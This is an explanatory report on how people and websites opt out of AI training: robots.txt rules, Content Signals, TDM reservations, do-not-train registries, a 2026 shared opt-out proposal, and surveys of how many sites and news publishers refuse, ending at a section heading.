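# How many people opt out of AI training, and what that says about consent

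## How can someone keep their work out of AI training, and how is use of that option counted?

Companies train generative AI models on very large collections of text, images and code. Much of this material comes from the open web, and some comes from people who use the companies' own products. Many of the people whose work or data is included have some way to refuse. A website owner can use a published file to tell AI companies' programs to stay out, or block those programs outright. An illustrator can add pictures to a list of works that developers should leave alone, and a chatbot user can change a setting. These are opt-outs, which means the use goes ahead unless the person refuses. Under an opt-in, the company must get the person's agreement first.

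Most creators tell pollsters that AI companies should ask them first, yet few people who could refuse have done so. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 reachable websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found an opt-out on 45,837 of them, about 1.3%. The comparison is rough, since the polls question working creators and Lawenda's sites include online shops, but the gap is wide enough to need explaining. People may mind less than they tell pollsters, or refusing may be harder and less widely known than it looks. The explanation depends largely on how people can refuse, because several methods are open only to those who run a website.

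### How pages, uploads and chats become training data

AI developers get web pages from crawlers, programs that visit sites and download what they find. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, while others rely on Common Crawl, an organisation that archives large parts of the web and makes the archive available to anyone. Developers filter the downloaded pages, assemble them into a dataset, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to fit that data. Each page leaves a small change spread over many parameters, which developers cannot readily undo for a single page.

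A platform doesn't need a crawler to train on the photographs or code that people post there, because the files are already on its servers. If a post is public, other companies' crawlers can fetch it too. Similarly, a company that runs a chatbot holds its users' conversations and may train on them.

Crawlers also differ in purpose. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three purposes, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a separate crawler for each. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for AI-backed search, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question requires it. The industry calls this last practice grounding when the model bases its answer on the fetched text. A newspaper may well want to keep its articles out of the next model's training data but still appear, with a link, in an answer about today's news.

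The separation is incomplete, however. Liu and colleagues point out that a page fetched for a live answer becomes part of the user's conversation, and a company that trains on conversations may train on the page too. Companies deny training directly on what their search crawlers collect, but site owners cannot check this.

### Files and tags on a website

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay out of all or part of the site. Site owners have used it since the 1990s, originally to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. A short file that turns GPTBot away looks like this:

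```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Each group names a crawler, then lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A single slash stands for the whole site, and the asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. So GPTBot should fetch nothing here, while ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot may fetch everything. A site owner who wants to refuse AI training in general has to know the crawlers' names and keep the list up to date. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, tracks 63 crawler names in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

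Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. When Liu and colleagues set up test sites, most large AI companies' crawlers obeyed the file, but ByteDance's did not. Only someone who controls a site can edit its robots.txt, and most owners never write one because their shop platform, hosting company or publishing software generates it. The file also covers only one address. Rasin, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an artist who opts out on a personal site but whose pictures still enter a dataset through Instagram.

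Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025 so that owners could refuse a use without naming crawlers. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* reproduces an example:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

Here every crawler may visit and search engines may list the pages, but nobody should train AI on them. Another setting, ai-input, covers the use of pages in live AI answers. Cloudflare automatically added such lines for the millions of sites that already used its managed robots.txt service. When the scheme began, Google had not committed to honouring them.

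EU law lets rightholders reserve the right to text and data mining (TDM), the legal term for automated analysis of large bodies of work. The TDM Reservation Protocol gives them a standard way to do so. The owner puts the reservation in a small file at a fixed address on the site, in the header that a server sends with each page, or in a tag in the page's code. The tag lets a publisher reserve a single article.

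The noai tag also sits in a page's code. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, created it in 2022 along with noimageai, a companion tag for images. No standards body has adopted either tag, and Liu and colleagues found noai on just 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

All of these methods are tied to a location on the web. Photographers can instead write a refusal into an image file's metadata, which travels with each copy unless someone strips it out. Stripping it out is easy, and Rasin notes that the method does not work for text.

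### The shared signal of October 2026

A proposal of 30 October 2026 would spare site owners the list of crawler names. Its author works on standards at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the grammar of robots.txt and writes a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go:

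```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This robots.txt group refuses AI training for the whole site except the press kit. It puts a new name on the existing User-Agent line instead of adding a new command. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that Google's software for reading robots.txt discards any line whose command it does not recognise, but keeps a User-Agent line with an unfamiliar name.

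Under Kelley's rules, a group addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk does not match the new name, so a site that already bars every robot has expressed no preference about training. The same is true of every robots.txt file that existed on the day of the proposal. A group that uses the new name does not itself stop a company from fetching the pages, provided the company leaves them out of training.

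Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would read the opt-out signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027, according to Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months" and kept its existing crawler controls in force (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Kelley told the IETF mailing list that Anthropic had begun building support. Meta has made no commitment, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

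The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. Google already lets owners use the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep pages out of both the training of its Gemini models and the grounding of answers in its Gemini apps. If a site uses the shared signal and has no rule for Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the site as having refused both uses. Microsoft will treat grounding as a separate choice that owners make page by page, with permission as the default. On 1 March 2027, it will also stop accepting two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals. Sasson noticed that as soon as Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all the other pages, so an owner who converts a few pages first removes the protection from the rest.

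The proposal has no official standing. The IETF lists version 00 as an individual submission that it does not endorse, and the draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless someone renews it. *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) still described it in those terms in late November. Anyone can submit such a draft, and more than a thousand arrive each year, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). The IETF's AI Preferences working group has meanwhile adopted two drafts of its own. One defines the categories of use, and the other, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt and a matching header. Cooper expects that backing from four such large companies could make Kelley's version the working standard whatever the group decides. Cooper also regrets that it has no counterpart for search, since two of the backers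 hold nearly the whole web search market.

Abu-Fadel reports other objections from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of the publisher coalition SPUR complained that the draft treats training as allowed until someone refuses. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive noted that the four companies have not promised to avoid material bought from third-party scrapers or taken from Common Crawl. Bannister's point seems more damaging in practice, because a page obtained that way can reach a model without any signatory's crawler reading the site's refusal.

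The same article reports that the four companies' crawlers made roughly a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publisher properties, and that only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests for the file, or up to a thousand a day for each property if they were spread evenly. A crawler does not have to reread the file before every page, so the low share is no evidence that the companies ignore it. Phillips also cites a workshop report by the Internet Architecture Board that found no means of monitoring whether they obey it.

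### Blocking crawlers at the network

A site owner who does not want to rely on crawlers voluntarily obeying a request to stay away can block them. The web server, or a service such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, recognises a crawler by its declared name, network address or behaviour, then returns an error, a puzzle meant for humans, or pages of fake content. Owners can set this up if they run their own server or route their site through such a service. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. An artist whose portfolio is on a hosted platform depends on the blocking options the host offers.

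A block stops a crawler from collecting pages for any purpose, including training, search and live answers. It fails against crawlers that the service does not recognise, and Liu and colleagues found that it could not stop AI training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. In Google's case, Google-Extended is only a label in robots.txt, and no crawler of that name visits sites. Google collects the pages with its ordinary crawler, so a site that blocked it would also disappear from Google's search results.

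Blocking also makes opt-outs harder to count. Lawenda's survey, for instance, searched published files, headers and tags for refusals, so a site that relies only on a network block would be counted as not having opted out.

### Registries and account settings

People without a website can instead use a do-not-train registry, where they list works or accounts that developers should leave out of training data. Anyone who can find and enter their works can use one, but it protects only against developers who consult it. Spawning, a company best known for such a registry, also introduced ai.txt, a file for website owners that developers' software reads when it downloads an image or recording for training. Some datasets consist of links, which developers follow months or years after a crawler gathered them. Because the software reads the file at download, a refusal made in the meantime can still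 take effect.

Account settings control what a platform or chatbot company does with its own users' material. ChatGPT, for example, has a switch that lets users choose whether OpenAI may train on their conversations. Only the account holder can change it, and the default applies until they do. A setting like this applies only to the company that offers it, so it doesn't stop outside crawlers from copying public posts or other people from uploading the same picture from their own accounts.

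Opting out by any method usually affects only future collection. Adding a line to robots.txt does not remove earlier copies from existing datasets, and a model already trained on a work keeps what it learned. Rasin argues that a true opt-out would require companies to retrain their models each time someone refused, and that even this would not reach synthetic data, machine-generated material that passes on traces of the original to later models. Someone who learns of the option in 2026 may reasonably conclude that it comes too late to be worth the trouble.

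### Uptake and its denominators

Uptake is the share of those able to opt out who have done so. It depends partly on what is counted as a refusal. Lawenda, for example, excludes sites that block all crawlers without mentioning AI. The choice of whom to count as able to opt out usually affects the figure more.

In an invented group of 1,000 illustrators who have made 50,000 pictures between them, 200 run a website each and the other 800 post only on platforms that offer no way to refuse AI training. Forty of the 1,000 have heard of robots.txt, and ten of those, all with websites, have used it to refuse. Because these ten are well established, they have 400 pictures each on their sites.

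| Denominator | Refused | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Websites | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Works | 4,000 | 50,000 | 8% |
| People who knew | 10 | 40 | 25% |

All four figures are correct, but only the 5% fits the definition of uptake, because 800 of the illustrators had no robots.txt file to edit. The 8% overstates the result if copies of the same pictures are on open platforms. The 25% may not hold for the other illustrators, because people who object to AI training are more likely to look for ways to refuse it, so the forty who knew about the option may differ from the rest.

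Measured rates of refusal depend heavily on which websites are counted. Lawenda cites an audit of three AI training datasets that found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 websites supplying the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of sites from the same datasets. Researchers also often take their lists of websites from Common Crawl, whose crawler cannot enter sites that block it. Leaving out these sites, which have refused, lowers the measured rate.

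IPTC's denominator of 504 includes publishers that blocked its crawler. IPTC warns that excluding them would raise every percentage, but that would happen only if their refusals still counted in the numerator. Excluding them from both the numerator and the denominator would lower the rate.

Indifference, friction and ignorance could each explain any remaining gap between what creators tell pollsters and what they do. Indifference means that people don't mind the use, or mind too little to act. Friction means that they want to refuse but are stopped by the effort or skill required, a lack of access, or the prospect of losing something. Ignorance means that they don't know about the training or the option to refuse it. Counting only people who knew removes ignorance from the rate but doesn't separate indifference from friction. For example, an illustrator who knows about robots.txt but posts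 only on Instagram, where users can't edit that file, still counts as someone who did not refuse.

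## How many websites refuse AI training?

Websites are easier to survey than illustrators or chatbot users, because anyone can read a site's robots.txt file. In October 2026 Lawenda checked these files across whole national lists of sites, which include ordinary sites as well as famous ones. Across five countries, 1.3% of sites refused AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% among German addresses (those ending in .de) to 3.82% among Czech ones, with Poland at 2.08% and Slovakia at 2.94%.

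Lawenda took the domains that Common Crawl had recorded in each country's zone between July and September 2026, added more for Poland from older crawls and by following links, and visited every one. The crawler fetched each site's robots.txt, ai.txt and llms.txt, its TDM Reservation Protocol file, and the headers and tags of its home page. The denominator is every domain that answered at least one request. This excludes dead addresses but includes sites with no robots.txt, which some other counts drop.

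A site counts as opting out if it uses the TDM protocol, gives a machine-readable instruction, or states a refusal in ordinary sentences in one of the text files. Machine-readable instructions are robots.txt groups that block a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, Content Signals lines with ai-train=no, and noai tags. Blocking GPTBot from a single folder does not count. The total includes sites that block only CCBot, although Common Crawl, which runs that crawler, also serves researchers and archivists. These sites make up 0.5% to 7.2% of opt-outs, depending on the country, and excluding them would lower each country's rate by at most 0.15 percentage points.

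To test the classification, Lawenda had a language model label 300 sites without seeing the original results, and its labels matched them on 299. To look for refusals the method had missed, Lawenda searched 20,000 supposedly silent sites in each country for words that a refusal would need and checked 100 of the hits. One was a real refusal, in an ai.txt file. A check this small can't rule out missed opt-outs on up to 0.41% of sites, which would raise the overall rate from 1.33% to about 1.7%.

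### Where site owners write their refusals

In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs rely mainly on robots.txt, through either rules against named crawlers or Content Signals lines. Rules against named crawlers are more common in Poland, Hungary and Germany. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, Content Signals account for 81% and 75% of opt-outs respectively, largely because one shop platform adds the line for its customers. Among sites that block crawlers by name, between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) list only one company's crawlers, so other developers may still collect their pages.

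The TDM Reservation Protocol is the main form of refusal on at most 1.73% of the sites that opt out. Lawenda found its file, containing a refusal, on between 1 and 173 domains per country. The protocol was just as rare in late 2023. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, searched 9.2 million Common Crawl records from that period and found the file 263 times, or about 0.003%. The header version appeared on 115 of 19.7 million pages and the tag version on 111. Common Crawl has since marked the post obsolete, but nothing newer suggests that the protocol has caught on.

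Other special-purpose signals are little more common. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found the noai tag on fewer than 0.2% of the million most visited sites. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026) reports figures from Originality.ai, which tracks more than 3 million websites. Subtracting the other file types from its total leaves about 397 sites with an ai.txt file in May 2026, at most one in 7,500. *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, examined about 4 million domains and found robots.txt dominant and ai.txt only beginning to appear, mostly on technology sites.

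The similarly named llms.txt is more common. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025), a chapter in a yearly survey of how websites work, found it on about 2% of sites. But llms.txt gives language models a short guide to a site's content, and Common Crawl says the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing". Counting it as an AI opt-out would overstate how many sites refuse training.

Content Signals have spread further than any of these, though they started late. Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains in spring 2026 and found them on 4%, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). IPTC counts them at 21 of 502 news publishers, or 4.2%. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found them on 26 of 569 websites of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, or 4.6%. All three figures count every site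 with a Content Signals line, including any that permit training, so they are upper limits on the share of sites that refuse training this way.

### The surge after August 2023

In August 2023, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* counts the robots.txt files with a rule for GPTBot in the HTTP Archive, which records technical details of millions of sites every month. The number rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August, 299,000 in September and 578,000 by November. Rules for Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers came later and spread more slowly.

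*Consent in Crisis* (2024), the audit of training datasets that Lawenda cites, covers the same period. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open collections of text filtered from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each collection, 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the 10.1 million domains that all three share. For each domain, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages.

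The headline figures count tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A token counted as restricted if its domain barred at least one crawler run by a large AI developer or web archive from the entire site. About 1% of the tokens in the full datasets were restricted in mid-2023, and 5–7% were by April 2024. Among the domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset. A small number of sites can withdraw a large amount of text, so the share of tokens is a poor measure of how many owners refused.

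Among the largest suppliers of text to C4, domains holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, against 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Few owners can have a reason to let Meta train on their articles while refusing OpenAI. Much of the difference probably reflects which companies owners had heard of, so the share blocking any one crawler understates the share who object.

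Longpre and colleagues also read terms of service and found restrictions on 45% of C4's tokens. Lawenda checked terms pages too, but found refusals on only 0.005% to 0.092% of reachable sites. The two results are compatible because the counting methods differed. Longpre and colleagues counted any clause against crawling and weighted sites by their amount of text, and general bans on automated copying are standard on large commercial sites. Lawenda counted only clauses that refuse text and data mining or AI training, and gave every site equal weight. Longpre and colleagues wrote that they made no assertion about whether a site without restrictions had consented.

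Liu and colleagues followed a fixed group of popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024, so that changes in the ranking would not be mistaken for changes in the sites' policies. They began with the 51,605 domains that appeared every month in the top 100,000 of Tranco, a popularity ranking built for research, and kept the 40,455 that had a robots.txt file in every Common Crawl release. By the end, 12–14% of the 2,551 most popular sites fully blocked at least one AI crawler, as did 8–10% of the rest. The share had risen faster among the most popular sites, then levelled off.

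Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Another 79 added rules that explicitly allowed GPTBot. A site owner can therefore refuse as an opening position in a negotiation and lift the refusal once paid.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured refusals in August and September 2025 across the million sites that Chrome users visit most. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot, 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot and 8.9% blocked Google-Extended. They also found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those same pages, after the text was already in the dataset.

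The most recent counts differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they cover different sites. The table includes a May 2026 survey by Thunderbit, a software vendor, of the top 10,000 sites.

| Count | Date | Sites | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | Oct 2026 | 3.4 million in five countries | Any published opt-out | 1.3% |
| Mehri and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 569 start-ups | Block on a training crawler | 3.2% |
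| HTTP Archive | 2025 | Millions, desktop versions | Any rule naming GPTBot | 4.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Aug–Sept 2025 | 1 million most visited | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Thunderbit | May 2026 | Top 10,000 | Block on an AI crawler | 19–23% |

The HTTP Archive figure was 2.9% in 2024, so the share of sites naming GPTBot grew by about half in a year. A site can name a crawler without refusing it, though. Vendors can also change the denominators of their counts without much notice. In 2025 Cloudflare reported that 7.8% of the robots.txt files on its top 10,000 domains disallowed GPTBot. Only 37% of those domains had a robots.txt file, so about 2.9% of all 10,000 refused GPTBot. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reports that a 2026 scan found a file on 78% of its most visited domains, after the company had removed ad servers, redirects and other addresses that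 nobody reads as websites. Cloudflare also announced in 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains were using its managed robots.txt to refuse training, but it gave no total from which to calculate a share (Cloudflare, 2025).

### Why popular sites refuse more often

In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, only about one site in a hundred appears on the Tranco list of popular sites, and those sites opt out 3.6 to 13.0 times as often as the others. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% refuse, compared with 0.70% of German sites overall. The ratio is lowest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where the platform that refuses on its customers' behalf serves thousands of small, unranked shops. Excluding files that platforms write, the ratios range from 6.5 to 15.9. After adjustment for country, platform and the use of Cloudflare, the odds of refusing (sites that refuse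 divided by sites that don't) are still 8.3 times as high for sites ranked between 100,000 and a million as for unranked sites, and 58.5 times as high for sites in the top 10,000.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the rate rises with site popularity, from 10.6% across the top million to 13.4% in the top 100,000 and 25.2% in the top thousand. But Thunderbit found no trend within the top 10,000, where every band it looked at fell between 19% and 23%.

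One explanation is that large sites have more resources. They employ people who read about new crawlers and know how to edit robots.txt, while the owner of a guesthouse website may never have seen the file. Liu and colleagues chose popular sites on this assumption, and it fits how quickly the biggest ones reacted. But skill alone is not enough. webhosting.today's *We audited the AI crawl posture of hosting companies* (2026) looked at the robots.txt files of 736 hosting, cloud and domain companies, whose business includes running other people's websites, and found "near-total silence" about AI crawlers. These companies know how to refuse, but either have not bothered or have decided against it.

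Popular sites may also have more to lose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 14% of entertainment and news sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites. A newspaper sells its text and may have to compete with a chatbot trained on it, while a shop uses its product descriptions to sell something else. The licensing deals also support this explanation, since a company only pays for permission that is worth something. It seems to me the better supported of the two explanations, but they're hard to separate with these data because news and entertainment companies also have web staff. Small sites with valuable content, such as illustrators' portfolios, would make a cleaner test.

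The third possibility is that small sites want AI systems to find them. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for charging AI agents for access to sites, Cloudflare has said that small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, describe the start-ups in their sample as sites that "exist to be found". Only 3 of the 569 blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 named no AI crawler.

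A wish for visibility explains why owners leave search crawlers alone, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving training crawlers alone, because an owner can block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and still admit its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Only 15 of the 569 start-ups had blocked a training crawler and left all the search crawlers open. The others may not know that they can, may not trust that the crawlers are really separate, or may want the next model to have learned about their product. The start-up data don't show which of these reasons apply.

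Site owners who write rules seem to treat search and training crawlers differently. TechnologyChecker's *Robots.txt AI crawlers blocking report* reproduces a Cloudflare snapshot of 4,242 robots.txt files from 28 September 2026, in which 295 files had a rule allowing OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, and 268 had a rule disallowing it. Rules disallowing training crawlers still outnumbered rules allowing them, although the number allowing them had grown faster over the summer.

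### The sites that Common Crawl cannot see

Lists drawn from Common Crawl omit most of the sites that block its crawler, CCBot. This loss can be measured in Slovakia, where the registry publishes the names of all 493,505 registered .sk domains. Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random, of which 2,254 were on the Common Crawl list and 7,746 were not. Of the 10,000, 7,787 responded. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Lawenda reports.

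| Slovak sites that answered | On the list | Not on the list | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 2,010 | 5,777 | 7,787 |
| Opt-outs that name CCBot | 7 | 159 | 166 |
| Other opt-outs | 52 | 117 | 169 |
| All opt-outs | 59 | 276 | 335 |
| Rate | 2.94% | 4.78% | 4.30% |

Overall, 335 of the 7,787 sites opt out, or 4.3%. This is closer to the 4.78% rate for sites off the list than to the 2.94% rate for sites on it, because about three quarters of the sites are off the list. Most of those are missing for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having few links pointing to them. Opt-outs that do not mention CCBot are about as common off the list (2.03%) as on it (2.59%), and chance could account for the difference. The gap comes from the sites that name CCBot, of which 159 are off the list and 7 are on it.

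Relying on the list would have given a rate of 2.94%, missing 1.36 percentage points, about a third of the true rate. Lawenda concedes that the list undercounts almost by definition, but the sample provides the size of the error. The other four registries do not publish their domains, so nobody knows whether the error is as large there. If it were, the German rate would rise to about 1.0% and the Czech rate to about 5.6%.

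The choice of list appears to matter at least as much in the Polish data. Among Polish domains from the same summer crawls that Lawenda used for the other countries, 1.32% opt out. The rate is 3.40% among domains Lawenda added from earlier crawls and 7.78% among those found by following links. A site that began blocking CCBot last year would be missing from this summer's crawls but still present in the older ones, which would produce this pattern. Because the lists differ, comparing Poland's overall 2.08% with the German or Czech figure doesn't show whether Polish owners are more or less willing to refuse.

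A study that uses Common Crawl does not necessarily miss sites that block its crawler, CCBot. A crawler has to read robots.txt before it can obey it, so the archive may hold a site's robots.txt even when it holds none of its pages. Liu and colleagues took their list of sites from Tranco and only the robots.txt files from Common Crawl, and CCBot was one of the two crawlers that their sites blocked most often. However, they required a robots.txt file in every release, which excluded 11,150 of the 51,605 popular sites. Some of these had no file, and others returned an error to Common Crawl, perhaps because they were blocking it. Excluding sites without a file raises the measured rate of blocking, while excluding sites that block crawlers outright lowers it.

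### Rules for everyone, and files that programs misread

Some owners use an asterisk to block all crawlers from a site, perhaps only to keep an unfinished site out of search results. Lawenda leaves these sites out. Including them would raise the range across the five countries from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%. Liu and colleagues also leave them out, and report that they made up less than 2% of the popular sites studied.

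Estimates can be higher when researchers count wildcard rules, which apply to all crawlers. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from a company that sells web-scraping tools, got its headline figure by adding the 12.7% of sites that name an AI crawler in a blocking rule to the 27.2% that it described as blocking all traffic by wildcard. But Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), the fuller report on the same 11,100 pages, lists a blanket block on just 1.4% of sites. Most of the 27.2% presumably block only some paths, such as an administrator's login page. Almost every site does this, and it has nothing to do with AI.

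The 10.6% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report for GPTBot probably includes some of these general refusals too. Of the robots.txt files they collected, 35.9% have rules for named crawlers, and 19.9% of those files name GPTBot. That is about 7% of all the files, too few to account for all the blocks. Rules addressed to all crawlers would account for the rest, and 4.0% of the sites also block Google's search crawler, which hardly anyone would do just to avoid AI training.

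The file is also easy to misread, because the asterisk group does not apply to a crawler that has its own group. Suppose the asterisk group closes the whole site and a second group bars GPTBot from one folder. GPTBot may then fetch everything outside that folder, but a program that only looks for a blanket block would record a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore used Google's own parser, and estimated that the parser Longpre and colleagues first wrote misread about 10% of files. Longpre and colleagues have since corrected it. The published shares were not necessarily off by a tenth, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel.

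Even when a parser reads a file correctly, researchers must decide what counts as refusal. Calvano shows that the video site Vimeo blocks GPTBot from everything except its blog and several marketing sections. Liu and colleagues would class that as a partial restriction and leave it out of their count of full blocks. Mehri and colleagues test six typical addresses and count a crawler as blocked if the file bars it from any of them, so they would count Vimeo as refusing.

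A parser can detect only refusals that are written in a file. Seven of the 600 start-up sites that Mehri and colleagues sampled returned an error to their program. The error may have come from a firewall, but the standard treats it as permission. If all seven had refused AI training, the share blocking a training crawler would have been 4.4% instead of 3.2%. A firewall that stops only known AI crawlers would have let the researchers' program through and left no sign of the block. Such blocks may be common among newer sites, because Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

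## What do publishers who know about the options choose?

News publishers are among the site owners most likely to know that they can refuse AI training. They make their money from text, the larger ones employ web staff and lawyers, and their trade press reports on each new crawler. Some react within weeks. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found from archived robots.txt files that 26 reputable news sites went from partly to fully blocking Perplexity's crawler in July 2024, the month after the AI search company made headlines for ignoring robots.txt. About half of publishers refuse AI training. If most site owners objected to it and failed to refuse only because they didn't know they could, nearly all publishers should be refusing.

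### How many news publishers block AI crawlers

IPTC checks the robots.txt files of a worldwide list of publishers on the first of each month. In the latest check, on 1 November 2026, 50.9% of the publishers it reached blocked none of the 63 crawlers it tracks, 24.2% blocked more than 20, and 38.1% blocked GPTBot, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). IPTC gives the number of publishers as 504, but its breakdown adds up to 509 and the percentages fit the larger total. Using 504 would raise each share by at most about half a percentage point.

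Publishers that block any crawlers tend to block many. Only 37 block between one and five, and 86% of those that block GPTBot also block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The list of 63 crawlers includes some with purposes other than AI training, such as the Internet Archive's, so the 49.1% that block at least one may include a few publishers that don't object to AI training.

Publishers could also write a refusal into their photographs' metadata, but most publish pictures without that metadata. IPTC found none of its metadata in the photographs of 377 out of 477 publishers. The Chicago Tribune's pictures, by contrast, began to carry credits, captions and a data-mining preference in September 2026, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch*.

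Lawenda cites a study by Fletcher, which found that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, three years before IPTC's figure of 38.1%. The drop probably reflects which publishers were sampled, because IPTC's 477 fully crawled sites come from 122 countries, about four from each, and many are leading titles in small markets.

The archived files track the same reputable news sites over time. Of these sites, 16.3% blocked GPTBot in September 2023, 45.1% in January 2024, 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later. Over that last year, the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%. Most publishers that wanted to block OpenAI had done so by May 2024, and afterwards they mainly added other companies to their lists.

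Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took their sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political leaning. As of May 2025, 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Both figures exclude sites without a robots.txt file, which are much more common among misinformation sites. Counting every working site would give about 58% and 7%.

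Popularity explains only part of this gap. The two groups behave alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites and diverge below that. Misinformation sites may want to reach more people through AI. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Fast Company Middle East it was no surprise that such sites would want AI companies to crawl them, and Liu and colleagues found that some popular right-wing misinformation sites explicitly invite GPTBot.

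Sites can also block crawlers without using robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 25.6% of misinformation sites and 24.8% of reputable ones refused to serve them. Of the 486 reputable sites that refused two Anthropic crawlers, 250 had no robots.txt rule against either one, so robots.txt counts miss some refusals. Some of IPTC's 50.9% may be blocking crawlers this way too. Hosting companies may have set up many of these blocks, though, so they are weak evidence of what the owners want.

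The rates differ again in larger samples and among richer publishers. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) covers 9,611 news and media publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) followed 30 large newspaper and news sites, including CNN and the New York Times.

| Count | Date | Publishers | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
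| IPTC | Nov 2026 | About 500 worldwide | GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Fletcher, cited by Lawenda | End of 2023 | Top sites in ten countries | OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | 3,179 reputable sites with robots.txt | Any AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Zhu | 2026 | Outlets rated high for factual accuracy | Any AI crawler | 47% |
| Zhu | 2026 | Outlets rated low for factual accuracy | Any AI crawler | 8% |
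| Zhao and Berman | From mid-2023 | 30 large publishers | An OpenAI crawler, at some point | About 75% |

All the rates for established publishers are many times the 1.3% that Lawenda measured for websites in general. Even so, a quarter of the largest publishers and about half of the wider group have not blocked these crawlers in robots.txt.

### Refusing training but not search

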